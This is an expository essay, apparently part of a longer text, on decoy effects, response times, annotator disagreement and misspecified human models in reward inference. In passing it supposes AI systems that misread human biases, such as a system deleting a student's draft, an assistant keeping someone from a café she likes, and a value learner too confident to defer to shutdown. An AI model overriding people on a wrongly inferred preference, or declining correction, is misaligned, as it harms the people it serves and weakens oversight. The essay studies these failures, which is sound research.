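It is also unclear what those 68 were doing. One popular theory is that a decoy widens the range of prizes or probabilities, which makes a given difference on that scale look smaller. Castillo doubled the ranges, but the effect did not reliably grow. When the extra gamble was worse than both of the others, the theory predicted the same shift as before, but choices moved slightly the other way. An economist who gives up random utility because of decoys therefore has no established theory to replace it.

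### Twenty seconds to buy petrol

People who follow a decoy because it changes what they want should be content with the result. If they follow it because they haven't finished comparing the options, giving them more time should weaken the decoy's effect.

Gaudeul and Crosetto tested this with a task that has a right answer. They gave 111 people in Grenoble €5 to buy three litres of petrol and let them keep the change. Each offer stated a quantity and a price, so people had to work out which was cheapest per litre. They had 20 seconds and could change their choice whenever they liked. The computer then drew one of the 20 seconds at random, and their selection at that second counted. This rewarded people for choosing something quickly and then improving on it.

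When people chose among three offers, 43% of first choices were for the target if its superiority to the third offer, the decoy, was hard to see, and 55% if it was obvious. Of the people who first chose the target, 36% later switched to the competitor when the decoy was obviously inferior, compared with 27% when it was not.

The published version, *Fast, Then Slow* (Gaudeul and Crosetto, 2023), adds a second experiment with 198 people. In both experiments, the attraction effect peaked within seconds, then fell to zero in one and to about a third of its peak in the other. Part of the decline came from slower people, who entered their first choices later and were less influenced by the decoy. The second experiment also found a tiny similarity effect and a reversed compromise effect, in which people favoured the extreme offers at first and then partly corrected themselves.

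Varying preferences don't describe this behavior well, because people don't want more expensive petrol for five seconds and then cheaper petrol for the next fifteen. The first choice looks like a sensible shortcut by someone who has noticed that one offer beats another but hasn't yet worked out how the third compares. In Natenzon's model, people learn about one option from another, so they can behave this way while their preferences stay fixed.

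Gaudeul and Crosetto cite three studies that complicate this account. In two, the effect grew as people's time limit rose from a second or two to several seconds. In the third, people's slower decisions showed more of the effect than their faster ones. The first two are consistent with the effect rising before it falls, since people need a moment to notice the decoy. The third is harder to reconcile, but people can spend a long time on a choice without revising it or having a reason to check it.

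The effect stayed large only when the target and the competitor cost exactly the same per litre. Most earlier experiments had aimed for this kind of balance. But a person who is indifferent between the two loses nothing by letting the decoy break the tie. Her choices violate regularity, although she has made no mistake and her tastes haven't changed.

Unlike the petrol choice, the beer choice has no correct answer, so an observer who treats the revised choice as the true preference is making a normative assumption. The assumption is fairly mild, since the chooser has endorsed the revised choice herself.

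### Decoys in real sales

Kato and colleagues ran a field experiment on a Japanese website where fans pay illustrators a monthly subscription. They emailed a random group of illustrators who offered two plans and encouraged them to add a decoy, a third plan that cost more than the more expensive of the two but gave the same rewards. The analysis covers 3,952 illustrators. Only 4.4% of those who received the email added a decoy, compared with 0.9% of the others.

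Kato and colleagues conclude that decoys increased sales, but the result for the whole sample narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054) and was clear only among illustrators with middling sales. They report a 5.7% gain in that group, but they seem to have misread their estimate, which is 5.75 on a logarithmic scale and would mean sales more than 300 times as high. The estimate for the whole sample implies that the email raised typical sales by about a fifth, although it led only about 3.5% of illustrators to add a decoy. Perhaps it also prompted some illustrators to promote their work.

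The extra money came from more subscribers, not from higher spending per subscriber, whereas an attraction effect should mainly move people from the cheap plan to the more expensive one. Among new subscribers in the middling group, average spending on the two original plans rose, but the increase was barely statistically significant. The experiment provides some evidence that decoys work on people spending their own money, but almost no evidence of how well they work.

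Supermarket data give a more believable estimate of the effect's size. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases in Britain. They compared pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and one better rated. A wine did about one percentage point better against its rival in shops where it beat the average of the other wines on both price and rating.

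This result counts against Luce's axiom but not against regularity, because Devine and colleagues looked only at customers who bought one of the two wines. If the other wines draw more customers away from the rival, the first wine's share of the pair rises even if it gains no customers. A random utility model can explain that.

### How much a violation should count

Random utility fails this test as a description of how people choose, because Castillo's gambles and the numerical versions of Frederick and colleagues' problems both produced shifts that no mixture of rankings can explain. The failure matters much less for prediction. A model that ignored the decoys would have been wrong by about 5 points for Castillo's safer gambles and 1 point for the riskier ones, and often by no detectable amount when people could see or taste the options.

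The error is also likely to be largest when people are nearly indifferent, and in those cases an adviser who picks the wrong option does little harm. The main exception is a deliberately designed menu. A shop that puts a decoy beside its most profitable product pushes every hurried customer toward that product, so collecting more of their choices won't average out the error.

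## Response times, repeated questions and the option to abstain

When two explanations predict the same choices, collecting more of those choices can't show which is correct. Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence, such as how long people take to choose, whether they give the same answer when a question is repeated, and whether they would rather not answer.

### Speed and strength of preference

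People usually choose faster when they prefer one option strongly. Psychologists have found this in judgments with a right answer, such as which of two numbers is larger, and in matters of taste, such as favourite colours. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) cites a study from outside the laboratory, which found that journal editors take longer to decide about papers near the borderline. The pattern is odd if people want to save time, because they spend longest on the choices that matter least to them. They probably do so because discovering that they are nearly indifferent takes longer than noticing a clear preference.

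Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed that choice frequencies alone reveal no preference unless we assume something about the noise. They use response times to replace that assumption. In their model, the time a person takes depends only on the size of the momentary difference in utility between the options. It gets shorter as the difference grows, but the model doesn't specify by how much. The noise can have any distribution with a mean of zero.

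Let $p_A$ be the probability that she chooses A, and let $F_A(t)$ be the probability that a choice of A takes her no longer than $t$. They prove that A has the higher utility on average if

$$p_A F_A(t) \ge p_B F_B(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

and the inequality is strict for some $t$. In other words, whatever deadline we set, she has chosen A by then at least as often as B.

To see why, call the momentary difference in utility $D$, with positive values favouring A. Each deadline corresponds to some size of difference, $v$. She chooses A before the deadline when $D$ is at least $v$, and B before the deadline when $D$ is at most $-v$. The condition therefore means that $P(D \ge v)$ is at least as large as $P(D \le -v)$ for every $v$. The average difference is

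$$E[D] = \int_0^\infty \left[P(D \ge v) - P(D \le -v)\right] dv$$

so it can't be negative. We don't need to know which time goes with which difference, only that shorter times go with larger differences.

The person who chooses A over B 70% of the time could have differences of either +5 and −1 or +1 and −5. Suppose she takes one second to choose when the size of the difference is 5 and two seconds when it is 1. In the +5 and −1 case, she makes every choice of A in one second and every choice of B in two, so A is ahead at every deadline and the condition correctly identifies A as better. In the +1 and −5 case, after one second she has chosen B 30% of the time and has not yet chosen A, so the condition fails.

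B is better, but that failure doesn't show it. With a long enough deadline, the condition requires her to choose A at least as often as B, so it can confirm the majority of her choices or leave the question open, but it can never show that the option she chooses less often is better. Still, little is lost by requiring the condition when the usual assumptions are true. If the noise is symmetric, as in the Boltzmann formula, the better option always satisfies it.

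Response times also provide information about how strongly she feels in different moods. In the choice between a certain $1 and a 1-in-20 chance of $20, the better option on average depended on how we scaled her utilities from one mood to another. One scaling implies that she chooses fastest when she feels adventurous and gambles, and the other that she chooses fastest when she feels cautious and takes the dollar. Timing her could therefore provide evidence against one of the scalings. This works only if a given speed reflects the same strength of preference in every mood. We need that assumption because her choices alone don't show how the strength of her preferences compares across moods.

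If the noise has the same symmetric shape for every pair of options, response times can also predict unobserved choices. Suppose the tea drinker chooses coffee over juice within two seconds on half of all occasions, and tea over juice within two seconds on 70%. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' theorem then predicts, without a formula for the noise, that she will choose tea over coffee 70% of the time. Two seconds must correspond to the average difference in value between coffee and juice, so 70% is the probability that tea's value exceeds juice's by at least that much. Because the noise has the same shape for every pair, this is also the probability that tea's value exceeds coffee's.

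### Circular preferences

A similar condition can detect circular preferences, which mixture tests of transitivity can't always distinguish from errors. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, replace the difference between two utilities with a strength of preference for each pair of options, which need not come from utilities.

When a person's changing moods make her majority choices form a circle, those choices should usually fail the response-time condition. Suppose she follows the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B a third of the time each, and gives her best, middle and worst options utilities of 2, 1 and 0. She chooses A over B two thirds of the time, but the difference in utility is then only 1, whereas it is 2 when she chooses B. Her choices of B are faster because the difference is larger, so the condition doesn't confirm a preference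 for A. In general, average utilities can't form a circle, so no mixture of rankings can strictly satisfy the condition for every pair in a circle. Adding errors that average zero doesn't change this.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani applied the test to two existing experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people chose up to 20 times from each of ten pairs while in a brain scanner. On average, the condition identified a preference for 57% of choices in the larger experiment and 77% in the smaller one. It identified every preference around a possible circle in 21% of cases in the larger experiment and 54% in the smaller one. Of those cases, 19% and 14%, respectively, were circular.

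One participant in the scanner chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 on 65% of occasions. The same person chose the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 on 90% of occasions, yet chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 on 60%. All three preferences passed the test. The participant seems to have given up small amounts of money for slightly better odds, but accepted much worse odds for a larger prize. Trade-offs like this were the most common source of circles.

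Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences can explain such circles, whatever noise it includes. That follows if we know the exact probabilities, but the experiments only estimate them. The last of this participant's preferences depends on a split of about 12 to 8, and 20 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about half the time. If someone made 20 choices by coin toss, with response times unrelated to the results, one gamble would still be level or ahead at every deadline about 35% of the time. That figure is for raw counts, and it would change somewhat with the smooth distributions of response times that the researchers estimated. Three such accidental preferences would form a circle a quarter of the time.

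Since 77% is far above 35%, most of the preferences the test identified in the scanner are probably real. But chance affects choices most when people are nearly indifferent, which is also when circles arise most easily. Near-indifference should make people slow, though, and in 54% of the circles of majorities in the larger experiment and 90% of those in the smaller one, the average response time for every pair was below the participant's median. I think some preferences are therefore likely to be truly circular, but the percentages are less certain than the theorem suggests.

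### When speed misleads

Benkert and colleagues show which conclusions depend on which assumptions about response speed. An observer can learn which option is better on average only if speed relates to preference strength in the same way for both options. A habit or a default can make the relation differ between them.

Suppose a person's difference in utility is +1 in favour of A in 60% of her choices and −2 in the rest, so B is better by 0.2 on average. A difference of 1 takes her two seconds and a difference of 2 takes one. She therefore chooses B faster than A, and the condition doesn't identify either option as better. But if A is the default and accepting it takes a quarter of the usual time, she makes all her choices of A in half a second. A is then ahead at every deadline, and the condition wrongly identifies it as better.

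Impulsive errors cause the same problem. An observer who took speed as a sign of strong preference would have trusted the hurried first choices in the petrol experiment too much.

Bias can mislead an observer even when response speed perfectly tracks how much better an option seems. If the tea drinker underestimates how long coffee will keep her awake, she may choose it quickly and often. An observer using the condition would correctly infer that coffee seems better to her on average. But the noise in her judgment doesn't average to zero, so the option that seems better isn't the one she wants.

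Response times also don't show whether variation comes from moods or mistakes. For the person with differences of +5 and −1, they establish that A is better by 3.2 on average. If the differences are moods, letting her choose is worth 3.5 on average, compared with 3.2 for always giving her A. If they are misperceptions of a fixed difference of 3.2, letting her choose is worth only 2.24. An adviser therefore can't tell from response times whether to keep offering her B.

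Pooling people also makes response times harder to interpret. In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) use response times to infer group preferences from surveys. If one side of a debate has faster readers, their answers may look like stronger opinions unless researchers correct for each person's usual speed.

### Response times in reward learning

Machine learning researchers have begun to use response times to infer rewards, often with the drift diffusion model of accumulating evidence. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) puts the thresholds at ½ and −½ and lets the evidence drift at a rate $d$, the difference in reward between two answers. With standard random noise, the probability of choosing the better answer and the average response time are

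$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{\tanh(d/2)}{2d}$$

The choice probability is the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 1. If we score choosing the better answer as 1 and choosing the other as −1, the average score is $\tanh(d/2)$. Dividing this by the average response time gives exactly $2d$, which is proportional to the difference in reward.

Response times help most when preferences are strong. Someone with a $d$ of 3 chooses the better answer 95% of the time, and someone with a $d$ of 6 does so 99.8% of the time, so an observer would need to see many choices to tell them apart. But the second person takes just over half as long to respond on average (0.083 versus 0.151 in the model's units).

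*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) bases its learning method on the same ratio of average choice to average time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the approach to complex reward functions, with a training objective designed so that small errors in modelling response times don't bias the rewards. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* studies how a system can adapt to a new kind of person from a few examples. It proves that choices alone aren't always enough for this, but that choices and response times together are enough if several annotators share the same rewards and follow the drift diffusion model.

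The drift diffusion model also offers a way to separate β from utility. A cautious person's thresholds are further apart, so she waits for more evidence and chooses more consistently. If her thresholds were twice as far apart and her drift half as fast, she would choose each option as often as before but take four times as long on average. We therefore need response times to distinguish how cautious she is from how strongly she prefers one option. Comparing two people this way assumes that their evidence is equally noisy, so it still requires a common unit.

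Response times may indicate the strength of a preference less reliably for chatbot ratings than for choices between snacks or gambles. An annotator who compares two long answers spends much of the time reading, and a delay caused by an interruption could be mistaken for a weak preference.

### Three explanations for an even split

Suppose 1,000 anonymous annotators compare two chatbot answers, and 500 choose each one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that this could happen in three very different situations:

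- Every annotator chooses at random, with a different answer from one occasion to the next.
- Half always prefer one answer and half always prefer the other.
- Nobody prefers either answer, but the form makes everyone pick one.

A developer should respond differently to each, by averaging out the noise, personalising the chatbot, or asking a better question. No statistical method lets the developer reliably choose among these from the 500:500 split alone.

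In Saravanan and colleagues' model, a preference for the first answer scores 1, a preference for the second scores −1, and the absence of a preference scores 0. An annotator with no preference tosses a fair coin if the form requires a choice. Each annotator has a stable average score, $m$, between −1 and 1. Three quantities then describe the annotators' responses to a question:

- μ, the average of $m$ across annotators
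- τ, the variance of $m$ across annotators, which measures persistent disagreement
- α, the share of responses that express no preference

Anonymous forced choices determine only μ. For an even split, μ is 0, and τ and α can take any values that add up to 1 or less. A 70:30 split narrows the range, but α could still be anything from 0 to 0.6.

### Asking again and allowing no answer

Asking the same annotators twice reveals τ. Score the two recorded answers as 1 or −1 and call them $Y$ and $Y'$. They disagree with probability $(1 - E[YY'])/2$. If they come from different annotators, $E[YY']$ is μ². If they come from the same annotator, and her answers are independent apart from her stable tendency, it is $m^2$ for her and $\mu^2 + \tau$ on average. Subtracting one rate of disagreement from the other gives

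$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2} - \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Persistent disagreement is therefore twice the difference between how often people disagree with one another and how often they disagree with themselves. The developer can find α by adding a "no preference" button and counting how many annotators press it.

Imagine that the 1,000 annotators consist of four groups:

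| Annotators | Number | $m$ | Expected to change their answer when forced to choose twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefer the first answer | 300 | 1 | 0 |
| Always prefer the second answer | 300 | −1 | 0 |
| Prefer each answer half the time | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Have no preference | 200 | 0 | 100 |

Two different annotators disagree 50% of the time, while 20% of annotators disagree with themselves when asked again. The gap is 30 points, so τ is 0.6. When annotators can abstain, 20% do, so α is 0.2. Because the split is even, the remaining 0.2 measures variation among people who have a preference each time they answer. The developer would learn that most of the disagreement is stable and that better phrasing might help with another fifth of the responses.

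Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the constructions in their proofs. They set up cases that called for averaging, personalising or asking again, and gave all three the same pattern of ordinary choices. A rule that used only those choices did little better than guessing. Repeats alone couldn't identify the cases that called for asking again, and abstentions alone couldn't separate averaging from personalising. Only using both identified all three reliably. These simulations confirm the algebra, but they don't show that real annotators satisfy its assumptions.

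The method may also require a lot of data. The closest case in the simulations was 0.13 from the boundary between two responses. For one question at that distance, the paper's formula guarantees the right response with 95% probability after about 9,000 repeated pairs, 36,000 ordinary choices and 570 answers with the option to abstain. The guarantee is very conservative, since the simulations used 512 ordinary choices and at most 64 of each of the other kinds. Still, a developer with two or three ratings per comparison could not apply the method to each comparison separately.

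### What repeated questions leave tied

Saravanan and colleagues assume that an annotator's second answer doesn't depend on her first. If people remember their first answers and repeat them to seem consistent, they will disagree with themselves too rarely, and τ will be too high. In the extreme case, all 400 annotators without a stable preference would do this, and τ would rise from 0.6 to 1.

Waiting longer between questions reduces this problem but changes which preferences count as stable. Some people in Birnbaum and Bahra's experiment later reversed their rankings. Their tastes would look permanent if a researcher asked the two questions close together, but like noise if the questions were further apart.

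Abstentions can also be hard to interpret, because people may abstain when the answers are equally good, when they can't compare them, or when they don't want to read them. It is also unclear whether people without a preference pick each answer equally often when they have to choose. If the 200 in the table always picked the first answer, it would win by 600 to 400, and repeating the question would make their habit look like a stable preference.

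Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that even stable disagreement need not reflect different values. If the instructions are vague, one annotator may consistently rate accuracy while another consistently rates style. If every annotator has the same bias, such as always choosing the longer answer, nobody disagrees or abstains, so neither measurement reveals the bias.

Errors can also hide stable differences between annotators. Suppose half the annotators prefer each answer and their preferences never change, but everyone mistakenly picks the answer they don't prefer 20% of the time. Each person's average score is then 0.6 or −0.6, so τ is only 0.36, even though all the disagreement in their actual preferences is permanent. To recover the true split, the developer would have to assume that changed answers are errors, as the true-and-error model does.

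The same data would fit people who never make mistakes but whose tastes favour one answer on 80% of occasions and the other on 20%, because errors and changing tastes can both make one person's answers vary. A developer could show annotators their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, but treating that reply as the true preference is again a normative assumption.

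## Learning from a wrongly described chooser: theorems and simulations

Suppose a value learner observes a person choosing between A and B. It initially assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that A is better for her by one unit of utility and that B is better by the same amount. It models her choices with the Boltzmann formula, with β set to 1. B is actually better, but a bias leads her to pick A 60% of the time.

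The formula gives A a probability of 0.73 if A is better and 0.27 if B is. Each time she picks A, the odds that A is better therefore rise by a factor of 0.73/0.27, which is $e$, or about 2.72. Each time she picks B, they fall by the same factor. After 100 choices, the odds are

$$e^{60-40} = e^{20} \approx 485{,}000{,}000$$

to one in favour of the wrong answer. After 1,000 choices in the same proportions they would be $e^{200}$, a number with 87 digits. More data makes the value learner surer of its mistake, because it treats the bias as noise.

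The observer's uncertainty does not prevent the error here. The value learner started with even odds on two possibilities, one of which was true. Starting at a million to one that B is better would only delay the error, since 100 choices would still move the odds to 485 to one for A. Treating β as unknown would not help either, because 100 choices turn even odds into $e^{20\beta}$, which favours A for every positive β. After 100 choices like these, the robot in the off-switch game would have almost no reason to defer.

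A value learner that allows for bias does better. One of its hypotheses could be that B is better by 1 and she overvalues A by 1.41, which predicts that she picks A 60% of the time. But she would also pick A 60% of the time if A were better by 1 and β were 0.41. No number of choices can distinguish these two explanations, so their relative odds would stay where they started. This avoids false certainty, but the answer then depends on a normative assumption.

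Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned in 2017 that a wrong model of people's errors can lead to arbitrarily bad results. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, repeat the warning and give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take. A system that instead attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

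### How wrong the assumptions can be

When decisions unfold over time, a system that infers rewards has to assume a discount rate γ and the dynamics of the environment, as well as a value of β. The discount rate is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, so with a γ of 0.99 it counts 99% as much. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads to each new situation.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which of these assumptions can be wrong without spoiling the result. They suppose that the system has unlimited data, knows the person's policy exactly, and finds a reward function that would produce this policy if its assumptions were true. The inference meets their weaker standard if the learned and true reward functions have the same best policies, and their stricter standard if the two rank all policies in the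 same order.

A system that assumes people always choose optimally can meet the weaker standard only if the assumption is exactly right, and it can never meet the stricter one. The tea drinker example shows that even a little error is enough to make it fail. If the system assumes she never makes mistakes, it must infer from her 30 cups of coffee that she finds coffee just as good as tea.

The Boltzmann formula tolerates more error. A system that uses it meets the weaker standard as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. Suppose someone likes tea best, then coffee, then juice, but chooses tea 50% of the time, juice 30% and coffee 20%. The system will correctly conclude that tea is best but wrongly conclude that juice comes second, an error that matters only when tea is unavailable. The system meets the stricter standard only if the person's choices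 follow the Boltzmann formula, and only its value of β can be wrong. A wrong β scales all the utilities by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. When the system learns from the biased chooser who picks A 60 times in 100, it fails even the weaker standard.

Skalse and Abate examined a third common model, maximum causal entropy, in which people seek reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. Its tolerance for error lies between those of the other two models.

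None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount rate, γ, or the dynamics. The result about the discount rate surprised Skalse and Abate, because researchers tend to choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. For example, a reward function might give a person 980 points for entering a café and take away 1,000 when she leaves one step later. If γ is 0.98, the later loss counts as 980 when she enters, so the gain and loss cancel and she behaves as if neither existed. A system that assumes a γ of 0.98 therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether the gain and loss belong in her reward function.

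Now suppose that her real γ is 0.99. The later loss counts as 990, so the pair amounts to a fine of 10 points per visit. An assistant that learned this reward function and then planned with her real discount rate might keep her out of a café she likes. The pair could also be a thousand times as large, with a fine of 10,000 points, and fit her behaviour equally well. (If the assistant plans with 0.98 as well, the same trouble arises when her true reward function contains a pair that cancels at 0.99.)

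Errors about the dynamics work in a similar way. If an action has two equally likely results, adding 1,000 points to one and subtracting 1,000 from the other changes nothing on average. If the real chances are 51% and 49%, the same change adds an average of 20 points each time she takes the action.

These results treat small and large errors in the inferred reward function alike, since two reward functions either match or don't. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. They showed that a system using any of the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they call very large, no matter how small the error in γ or the dynamics is.

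A slight error in the observed behaviour can be worse still. Skalse and Abate proved that, in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann formula, two policies can be almost identical even though their reward functions are almost exactly opposed. This can happen when someone is close to indifferent. With a β of 1, someone choosing between A and B picks A 50.25% of the time if it is better by 0.01 and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. If she really is nearly indifferent, the mistake does her little harm. But someone who cares a hundred times as much and has a β of 0.01 makes exactly the same choices, and for her the mistake would be serious.

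### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also began with a negative result. They showed that when actions are continuous, they could construct, for any set of observed actions, a hypothetical person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose reward the system would get badly wrong. This person is unusually likely to take exactly the actions that the system observed, and Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

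Their positive result concerns a reward function with adjustable parameters θ, such as how much a person values reaching a goal. Let θ* be the true value and $\tilde\theta$ the value that fits best under the assumed model. They proved that, on average,

$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,E\left[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

where $\pi^*$ is how the person really behaves and $\tilde\pi$ is how the model says she would behave with the same reward. The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the situations she meets. The number $c$ measures how quickly the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value.

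The bound is informative when the bias is small. Suppose B is better by 1, the value learner now considers any difference between −1 and 1, and the person's bias adds a fixed amount to her utility for A. The Boltzmann formula predicts that she picks A 27 times in 100. If she picks it 30 times, the value learner estimates the difference as −0.85 instead of −1, a squared error of 0.023. The bound is 0.026. But if she picks A 60 times, the value learner estimates +0.41, a squared error of 2.0. The bound is then 6.3, which is uninformative because the squared error can't exceed 4 anyway.

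Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. In three small grids, a simulated person could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer place worth 1 point, and the system had to infer the goal's value. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping off course, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the system's model of the person.

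Hong and colleagues also tested real people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They collected flights from 10 people and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer the landing pad's position from how people flew, and its estimate improved as the researchers shifted its model of the player from near-perfect play towards the way people really flew.

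### Which assumptions divide them

The two sets of theorems seem to disagree about whether a slightly wrong model is good enough because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate reply that this is false in most real problems. The café example illustrates the problem, because a pair of any size fits the data equally well. No such pair could arise in Hong and colleagues' experiments, because the system had only one number to infer.

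Hong and colleagues also need a condition called strong log-concavity, which keeps $c$ above zero. Roughly, once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it cannot become more attractive again as θ rises further. Most of the biases they simulated seemed to satisfy this condition, but they give a simple navigation problem that does not satisfy it. Skalse and Abate call the condition opaque and object that nobody has shown when to expect it to hold.

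Hong and colleagues also measure error differently from Skalse and Abate. They compare the parameters directly, so utility differences of +0.01 and −0.01 count as very close, even though they imply opposite choices. Skalse and Abate's scale puts these two values as far apart as possible.

Even where Hong and colleagues' assumptions hold, an error that shrinks in proportion to the model's error can still be large. They bound the KL divergence that results from a wrong discount rate $\tilde\gamma$ by

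$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma^*$ is the person's own rate. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and rates of 0.98 and 0.99, this comes to 400. The divergence for the person who picked the worse option 60 times in 100 was only 0.24.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a system can assume about what people want. If it can assume that a pilot wants to land on a pad and only has to find the pad, a rough model of the pilot may be enough. If the reward function could be anything, a rough model may not be enough. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid their negative results, as long as the true one is not ruled out.

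### Writing a bias into the model

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) write that no model of human behaviour is likely to be free of error outside narrow domains. They describe two ways to reduce the error: building known biases into the model by hand and learning the biases from data.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) took the first approach. It modelled people who may have false beliefs and who discount hyperbolically, so that a reward $d$ steps away counts $1/(1+kd)$ as much as an immediate one. Such discounting can make people abandon their plans. Suppose $k$ is 1 and a woman values a meal at a vegetarian café at 20 and a donut at 12. When the donut shop is three steps away and the café five, the donut is worth 12/4 = 3 to her and the café 20/6 =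 3.3, so she sets off for the café. Two steps later the donut is worth 12/2 = 6 and the café 20/4 = 5, so she stops for a donut.

A sophisticated chooser, unlike a naive one, foresees this and may take a longer route to avoid walking past the donuts. Evans and colleagues wrote both types as short programs, then used a few walks around a small map to infer the utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise that might have produced those walks.

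In their most telling example, the walker ends up at a donut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the walker prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café.

They then showed the same three walks to 50 people, of whom 54% inferred a preference for the café. They count this as agreement with their model, but it is too close to an even split to show much. They report a 95% margin of 7 points, but that is about one standard error, and the 95% margin is about 14. Their other experiments give better support. In one, 120 people who knew that the walker had visited the café before judged explanations of a single walk, and they rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the most plausible. Other people, who knew nothing about the walker, more often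 suggested a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer donut shop was open.

The model also makes the normative assumption that the undiscounted utilities are what the walker wants, so eating the donut counts as a lapse. Someone whose taste for donuts rises as she gets closer to one would take the same walks, but she would want each donut at the time she ate it.

### Learning the bias from data

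Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn them. They trained a neural network as Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. Since behaviour alone can't separate the planner from the reward function, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the system knows her rewards in some of the tasks or that she is close to optimal.

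They tested this on simulated people in grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. Some planned perfectly. Others were naive or sophisticated about temptation, saw only nearby rewards, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise, which made 12 in all. Every method had 8,000 demonstrations. When the system knew some of the rewards, it used 7,000 to learn the planner and inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000.

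The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred rewards, in per cent:

| Simulated person | Network that assumes optimal choice | Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | Network that learns the bias from known rewards | Exact planner that assumes optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 96.1 |
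| Boltzmann noise only | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| Naive, with Boltzmann noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

Learning the bias beat assuming the wrong one on average. But the networks were imperfect planners, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this lost more reward than learning the bias gained. Their evidence was that, for an optimal person, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward and the learned planner about 87%. The table supports this conclusion only for simulated people who made no random errors. For those people, the exact planner did better than the learned one even when they had a bias it didn't allow for. When the simulated people had Boltzmann noise, assuming they chose perfectly was sometimes disastrous, as one would expect from Skalse and Abate's theorem.

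Shah and colleagues also trained a network without known rewards or a starting point of near-optimal planning. It predicted an optimal person's moves in new grids 72% of the time, more often than any of their other methods, but acting on the rewards it inferred earned less than 3% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted only 26% of the same person's moves, partly because several moves are often equally good, but acting on the rewards inferred with it earned 98% of the maximum. A developer who chose whichever of these methods best predicted behaviour would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

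### When a bias reveals more than rationality does

One might expect a rational person to be the easiest to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this is often false if the system knows the person's bias. They started from the Bellman equation, which gives the value $V$ of a situation $s$ to a perfect planner:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\,|\,s,a)\,\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

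The planner picks the action $a$ with the highest expected total of immediate reward $r$ and discounted future value. Chan and colleagues produced biases by changing one part of this calculation at a time. Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann average gives noise, changing the probabilities $P$ gives optimism or an illusion of control, and lowering the discount factor γ gives short-sightedness.

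The simulations tested these biases in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 situations and two actions. The reward function was one of 64 possibilities, and the system updated its beliefs about them exactly. After 30 observed steps, every bias except one based on prospect theory had at least one strength at which the person's behaviour revealed more about her rewards than a rational person's would have. Moderate optimism revealed the most.

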